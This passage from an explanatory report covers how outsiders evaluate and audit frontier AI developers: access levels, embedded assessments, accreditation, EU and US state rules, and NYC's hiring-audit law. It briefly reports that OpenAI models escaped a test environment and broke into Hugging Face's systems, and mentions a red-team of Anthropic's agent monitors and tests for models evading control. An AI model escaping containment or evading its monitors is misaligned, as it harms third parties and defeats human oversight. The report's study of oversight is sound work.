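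OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* similarly lists independent evaluations, reviews of the company's methods and probing by subject experts, but not reruns of the company's own tests. A buyer who reads that outsiders tested a model should therefore not assume that anyone repeated the developer's measurements.

### Access levels and assurance levels

The access a developer grants limits what an evaluator can find. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

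**AL1** lets the evaluator send prompts, read the answers and the model's written reasoning, and see basic information such as the system prompt. The evaluator can also switch off safety filters and try a version that the developer has not trained to refuse. For the chatbot, switching off the filters would show whether the 2.0% depends on one that some customers may not have.

At **AL2**, evaluators have more control over how the model picks its words, can see the probability of each word it writes, and can train it further on their own data. If the first word of an answer shows whether the model will refuse, an evaluator at AL2 can read the chance of a refusal almost directly. At AL1, the evaluator would need about 250 answers to the same prompt to estimate a 20% refusal rate to within 5 percentage points.

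**AL3** gives the evaluator access to the model's internal calculations and the full records of the developer's own tests. The evaluator could look for internal signs that the chatbot recognises a test, or check whether the developer ran the test 20 times and reported only the best score.

All three levels give evaluators at least 20 business days, which the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. In practice, evaluators got one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The researchers think developers can provide AL2 today, but as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tested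 a commercial developer's closed model with AL3's full access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels, that measures how much an audit's readers still have to take on trust. The last column of the table below applies each level to the 2.0%.

| Level | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and mainly assess one system | A firm tests the chatbot and accepts the developer's word that customers get the same version |
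| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at the whole company | The firm also reads the release records and asks staff about unreported test runs |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted; not yet feasible | The firm checks the release records against the company's servers |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company; not yet feasible | The firm can exclude a specially prepared chatbot with forged records |

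The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The AAL and AL scales can diverge. An evaluator could have full AL3 access to one model and still take the developer's word that customers get the same version, which would leave its report near AAL-1.

### What developers have let evaluators publish

Developers usually grant access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has disclosed more than most about its terms.

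In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this the first embedded assessment of an advanced AI developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access similar to an employee's, usually in the company's offices. Anthropic received the resulting 26-page report, while only some METR staff received a redacted version (METR, 2026). METR published more detailed findings in May.

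The next embedded assessment, at OpenAI in July and August, lasted six days. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine some of the relevant data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

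Contracts can also give the developer final say over what reviewers publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes and kept all their conclusions.

A developer's power to block reviews affects what readers can infer even from the reviews it allows. If a developer commissions five reviews and blocks the two critical ones, the public sees three favourable reviews, all of them honest. Readers of a single review therefore have reason to ask whether the developer could have blocked it.

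Evaluators can at least describe what is missing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### The letter of September 2026

When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft voiced support. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

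The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on September 18. To be credible, it argues, an embedded evaluation has to meet at least five conditions:

1. The evaluator has full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest. The company does not own or govern it or give it other significant business, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. Each company hosts several evaluators with different expertise, who may say publicly where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
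3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
4. The company does not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive them.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior staff who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with employees.

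Unlike a ban on result-based fees, the fourth condition addresses the evaluator who could lose $800,000 a year. The letter does not specify where the money should come from.

### What the companies have done since

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Whether Accenture meets the letter's first condition depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic.

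The METR team has six members, who use Anthropic's laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto over their reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model design (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms come close to the letter's conditions on publication and access.

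OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four evaluators:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
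- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. He quotes Apollo Research's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can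 establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that the team discarded 20 failed test runs. If OpenAI will not confirm this and the evaluators find no other proof, the evaluators cannot report it. They may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits their conclusions, which is useful but much weaker than reporting the discarded runs.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is mostly supplementation. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned OpenAI down. A buyer of OpenAI's products should probably give Goodfire's work less weight than METR's as an outside check.

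Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and that the two organisations are too close. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote this before Anthropic gave up its veto, but the new terms do not address the points about social ties or staffing. Such ties matter more when an evaluator has to interpret ambiguous evidence that the public cannot see than when it reports a count that anyone could repeat.

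### Why access is not evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

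METR disclosed all this and listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. Readers know that a capable outsider saw the evidence and what it concluded, which is more than Anthropic's word alone would give them, but they cannot check the reasoning without seeing the redacted evidence.

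Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an auditor needs a definite claim to check and an accepted way to check it, and that research on whether humans might lose control of AI has produced few of either. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra adds that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden, so the evidence should be public. This seems right for open research questions, where progress depends on many people arguing over the same evidence. The argument is less persuasive for simple facts. For example, an evaluator with access to Anthropic's records could establish which version of a model customers received without publishing the records.

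Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is itself talking with Anthropic about a role as an evaluator.

A company that must keep its evidence secret could let a second evaluator repeat the analysis. Both evaluators would see the same material, reach their conclusions separately and publish how far they agreed. The letter's second condition would allow this, although it asks for evaluators with different expertise and does not require two to examine the same question.

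### Whether companies act on the findings

A finding also has to cost the developer something, or at least lead to a repair. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for public evidence that companies respond. The study worked in four steps:

1. The researchers collected 449 reports that governments' AI institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 separate findings about advanced models.
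2. They kept 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a real hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.
3. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
4. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company had to have documented it publicly and credited the finding.

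They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

A company that repaired a fault without saying so, or without naming the evaluator, counts as not having responded, so the share of findings that companies ignored could be lower than 86%. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings counted as unanswered, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%. Some findings may also have been wrong, and the researchers had to judge which ones were significant. Casper is not a neutral observer, since he signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter and co-wrote both papers on access.

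Outside work has sometimes led to changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites safety problems that British and American government testers found and developers fixed before release. METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report and expected the company to revise the public version accordingly. A rewritten report would probably not count as a response in the Belfer study, which looked for measures that reduce a risk.

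The study's best-supported finding is that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company acted. That weakens deterrence even if companies are conscientious, because a developer that fixes faults quietly looks the same as one that does nothing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and that the developer state publicly which recommendations it will adopt and how. The developer would also report its progress and make one senior employee accountable for the response. These steps would take little effort and would make a developer's silence much easier to interpret.

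### Accreditation and the firms that want it

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a programme to accredit auditors, with different grades and specialities, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The nonprofit would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Database vendors already had to use certified auditors in the 1990s. Accreditation would help a hospital that cannot tell whether a testing firm is competent.

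Accreditation would work best for tasks with an agreed procedure, such as rerunning a harness or measuring a grader's errors. If Cotra is right that no settled methods exist for the most serious risks, an accreditor would have little to test candidates on. It might certify people for following a checklist that nobody has validated, a danger the paper acknowledges.

Some people who argue for accreditation stand to gain from it. The paper's contributors include staff of UL Solutions, which sells product testing and certification, and of the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer. Others work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Accreditation can keep new competitors out, and the paper also asks governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, which would bring auditors more customers. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, and the contributors also want a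 body that could discipline auditors like themselves. But smaller evaluators and buyers should have a say in the entry requirements.

### Pooled fees and a clearinghouse

Accreditation leaves the developer free to choose among accredited firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A clearinghouse could address both problems by collecting developers' payments in a common fund, picking a qualified evaluator at random, and paying the evaluator a fixed fee.

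The developer could no longer choose the firm that would report 1.5% over the two that would report 2.0% and 3.5%. It would have a one-in-three chance of drawing the firm that would report 3.5%, which is above the 3% cap. Reporting 3.5% would not reduce that firm's chance of getting the next job. The clearinghouse could also keep a public list of every test it commissioned, so that readers would notice a missing report.

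But a lottery needs enough qualified entrants, and the Frontier Model Forum observes that few organisations can do this work. If only two can test for biological weapons, choosing between them at random barely matters. Developers could also dominate the fund's board. And as long as participation is voluntary, a company that dislikes its evaluator can leave, so the clearinghouse would work better if large customers refused to accept results from outside it.

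A different objection applies to any scheme that relies on evaluators. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic who has worked with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. If outsiders must prove there is a danger, a week of testing that finds nothing can seem reassuring. A customer can partly avoid this by requiring the developer to show that the chatbot stays below the cap, and by treating an inconclusive test as a failure.

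### Checking by anyone

Developers do not have to choose the checkers. *FLARE-AI* (2026) argues that policy discussions focus too much on companies' own staff and contractors and overlook independent researchers. Many more people work outside a developer than inside it, and together they know more languages and professions. They also have no contract to protect and can respond quickly when a problem appears. For example, a Spanish-speaking nurse might notice within minutes a fault that 500 English prompts would not reveal.

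Open checking works particularly well for the 2.0% figure if the vendor has published its test, because anyone with an account can send the prompts. It can't cover models that a company uses only internally, or records of how it trained them. Volunteers also choose what interests them, so a dull but important product may go unchecked.

Researchers may also fear that a developer will close their accounts or sue them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. Without waiting for a law, a developer could promise in its terms of use not to penalise such research and to let researchers publish their results, something database vendors long refused to allow.

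## What laws and official standards require

A developer that voluntarily lets outsiders check its tests can stop doing so. Since 2024, the European Union and several US states have adopted rules on how developers of the most advanced models must assess and report dangers. The table compares these rules with a voluntary White House agreement and an older city law on hiring software.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Must the method be public? | Must the result be reproducible? | Who may check? | What follows from failure? |
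|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice (in force; signing the Code is voluntary) | Only a summary; details go to the regulator on request | Yes, under the Code, but no outsider has to rerun the test | The EU's AI Office; independent evaluators, with exceptions | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | No | The state; developers disclose any use of outside evaluators | Up to $1 million per violation |
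| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | A safety framework | No | The state | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027; audits from 2028) | A safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and audit results | No | An independent auditor, every year | Among other things, publicity for a bad audit |
| White House accord (signed September 2026) | No | No | An "independent" auditor, which the accord does not define | Nothing enforceable |
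| New York City Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | The formula and the resulting ratios | Only the last step of the arithmetic | An independent auditor, every year | $500 to $1,500 per violation for skipping the audit, nothing for a bad ratio |

None of these rules requires developers to publish a test in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it. Most would not even cover the 2.0% figure. California's law, for example, concerns catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The rules apply to developers or employers, and largely not to companies that only sell measurement tools.

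### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but the article does not name any. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Developers can comply without signing the code, but the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

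The Code's chapter on safety requires evaluations to have three qualities:

- **Internal validity** means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test. A developer can show this with a large enough sample, repeated runs, disclosed settings and precautions against training on the test items.
- **External validity** means that the result also holds outside the test, which a developer can support by documenting how the test differs from real use.
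- **Reproducibility** means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that other researchers can check them.

A vendor that had to meet all three would have to report more than the 2.0% figure. It would also have to explain whether one run of 500 prompts was enough, whether single questions in English resemble what customers ask, and what another team would need to repeat the test.

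However, the Code is lenient about how developers show reproducibility. Its examples include a successful rerun by an independent third party, a secure release of the data and code to the AI Office (the Commission's regulator for AI), and the use of publicly available tools and technical standards. Because "and/or" joins these options, a developer could argue that it had complied even if nobody outside the company had repeated anything, although the AI Office could still ask for more evidence.

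The public sees much less than the AI Office. Developers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and be ready to give it to the office. They publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. A summary could report the 2.0% and describe the test in a sentence.

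The Code also requires testing by qualified independent evaluators, as well as by the developer. During the drafting, one submission proposed that the Code only encourage independent testing, because few people were qualified to do it. Under the final text, a developer is exempt if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The second exemption requires, among other conditions, that the new model score no higher than the old one on quick tests of the relevant capabilities. The developer can run those tests itself, so an error in them could exempt the model from the independent testing that might have caught the error.

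One clause bars developers from storing or analysing what an evaluator sends or receives during a test unless the evaluator permits it. This helps evaluators who keep their prompts secret.

The AI Office can enforce these duties from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, which is enough to deter a developer even if the chance of being caught is fairly low.

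### Official standards that people have to buy

Under Article 55, developers can rely on the Code until a harmonised standard replaces it. A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers.

Such a standard could become the specification for an AI safety test, setting the number of runs, the method of checking graders and the scoring rule. But standards bodies usually sell their documents and hold copyright in them. A university lab might therefore have to buy a standard before it could check whether a vendor had followed it, and it could not post the text beside its results for readers to compare. The European Commission, by contrast, offers the Code as a free download.

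The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*. In 2018, two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court upheld the refusal in 2021.

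The Court of Justice overturned both decisions on March 5, 2024. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law requires. The public interest in disclosure therefore outweighed the commercial interests.

A harmonised AI standard would have the same kind of legal effect, so the court's reasoning should apply to it too. The ruling rests on the public's right to see documents that the Commission holds. The court did not decide whether copyright protects standards, so a researcher who obtains one this way may still not be free to republish it. The ruling also does not give access to the many international standards that companies cite voluntarily and that have no such role in EU law.

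Reading the standard may not be enough to repeat a test either, because a standard can require a company to keep records of its tests and correct its mistakes without specifying any test. Two vendors could report results of 2.0% and 6.0% for the same chatbot and both comply with the standard.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in effect the longest of the three state laws, at less than a year. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report before they release a new advanced model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require developers to involve them.

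The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national and international standards, in the wording quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The developer does not have to adopt any particular standard. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

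SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the framework duty covers. In the earlier example, overstating a result brought in $1 million, and publication raised the chance of exposure to 22.4%. A $1 million fine would add only $224,000 to the expected cost of overstating, so most of the deterrent would have to come from losing customers.

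New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and registration has already opened, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on the bill.

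The coalition says such audits are meant to verify that a company follows its safety protocols and the law, which is different from checking whether its measurements are right. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to running a 500-prompt test before each release. An auditor could confirm from the records that the developer ran the test, got 2.0% and reported it, without running any prompts. If the scoring program skipped answers it could not read, the auditor could miss that error.

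States are also starting to decide who may call themselves an auditor. California's AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits, while SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for them. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) emphasises that even skilled assessors struggle to build tests that measure what they intend. These state measures, like accreditation in general, will do little about that problem.

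The state laws also face federal opposition. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order against the costs of "varying State laws" among the president's achievements. Congress has tried to override such laws but has not agreed on a federal replacement.

### What twelve safety frameworks promise

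California can fine a developer for breaking the developer's own safety framework, so the wording of these frameworks matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

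A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% in the category that covers risk analysis and evaluation. The low scores are therefore partly due to companies not adopting each other's best practices, but for evaluation, even the best available practices fall well short of the standard.

These frameworks give outsiders little basis for demanding to rerun a test. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, which is a smaller step than letting an outsider repeat a test. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the commitments are often too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them.

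California's fines may give developers another reason to promise less. A developer that promises "an outside lab will rerun our main safety tests before every release" violates its framework if it misses one rerun, while one that says it "may seek outside replication where appropriate" can hardly break its promise. Stelling and colleagues note that what legally counts as a violation is still unclear. A legal minimum, such as one outside rerun a year, would remove the advantage of promising less.

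The scores warrant some caution because they reflect what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and because the researchers work for SaferAI, which helped develop the approach behind the criteria. Some frameworks have probably changed since they were scored. But the researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can identify the passage in dispute.

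They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. SB 53 addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

### The White House accord and federal purchases

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them:

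1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Basu (2026) describes it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as formalised self-regulation, although the text mentions that laws may follow.

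The accord gained deadlines in December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

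Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires. One company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, another could hire a firm with no other ties to it, and both could say they had complied. Desai runs an audit firm that would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is sound.

The federal government has also been secretive about its own methods. A June 2026 executive order led to a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. In September, the advocacy group ARI sent the president a coalition letter asking for the framework's release (ARI, 2026). If reviewers use an unpublished method, buyers learn very little from a company's statement that its model "passed federal review."

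White House budget office memos from 2025 require federal agencies to monitor and evaluate the AI they use. Agencies' contracts must let them test AI that affects the public or has high stakes. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school whose licence for an AI product would have forbidden any "test or review" of it, a term that a federal agency could not properly have accepted under these rules. The school had the ban removed in last-minute negotiations.

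For "high-impact" uses, agencies must also test a product under realistic conditions before deploying it. A reviewer who works for the agency but is independent of the project looks for gaps in the agency's written risk assessment. A federal hospital that bought the chatbot for such a use could not simply accept the vendor's 2.0% figure. But the hospital is a customer, so its check is second-party, and the memos, as Ho and colleagues describe them, do not guarantee that other buyers see the results.

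### New York City's Local Law 144

Most of these rules are too new for anyone to know whether they work, but New York City has required published measurements of a different kind of software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tools, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the results online and notify candidates.

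The main result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.60 |

If the auditor compared only men and women, the rates would be 30% and 24% and the ratio 0.80. Comparing only white and Black applicants would also give 0.80, so both results would just satisfy the four-fifths rule from the federal hiring guidelines. The city requires auditors to calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity as well, which reveals the 0.60. (For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.)

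Anyone can divide 18% by 30% to confirm the published ratio, but checking the 18% would require the applicants' records, which the employer does not have to publish. The ratio also has little to do with whether the tool chooses good workers, since a tool that picked applicants at random would get about 1.00 for every group.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes the 0.60 has complied. But the published ratio could help people who sue the employer for discrimination under other laws, which gives employers with bad results a reason not to publish.

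For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues measured compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3%). Employers without a posted audit may still have obeyed the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Employers largely judge for themselves whether their tools do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance".

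The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years, which is not surprising because rejected applicants may never learn that software was involved. The city's helpline also misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls, so even people who tried to complain could fail. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

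Each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation, so the fines for 30 days could total as much as $44,000. But an employer that thinks it has almost no chance of being caught can ignore them.

The state AI laws avoid part of this problem because they cover developers based on revenue and computing power, which are easier to establish than how much a manager relied on a piece of software. New York City could get a similar benefit by requiring every large employer to publish either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no tool covered by the city's law. Publishing neither would then be a violation that anyone could spot, and a false statement could be investigated.
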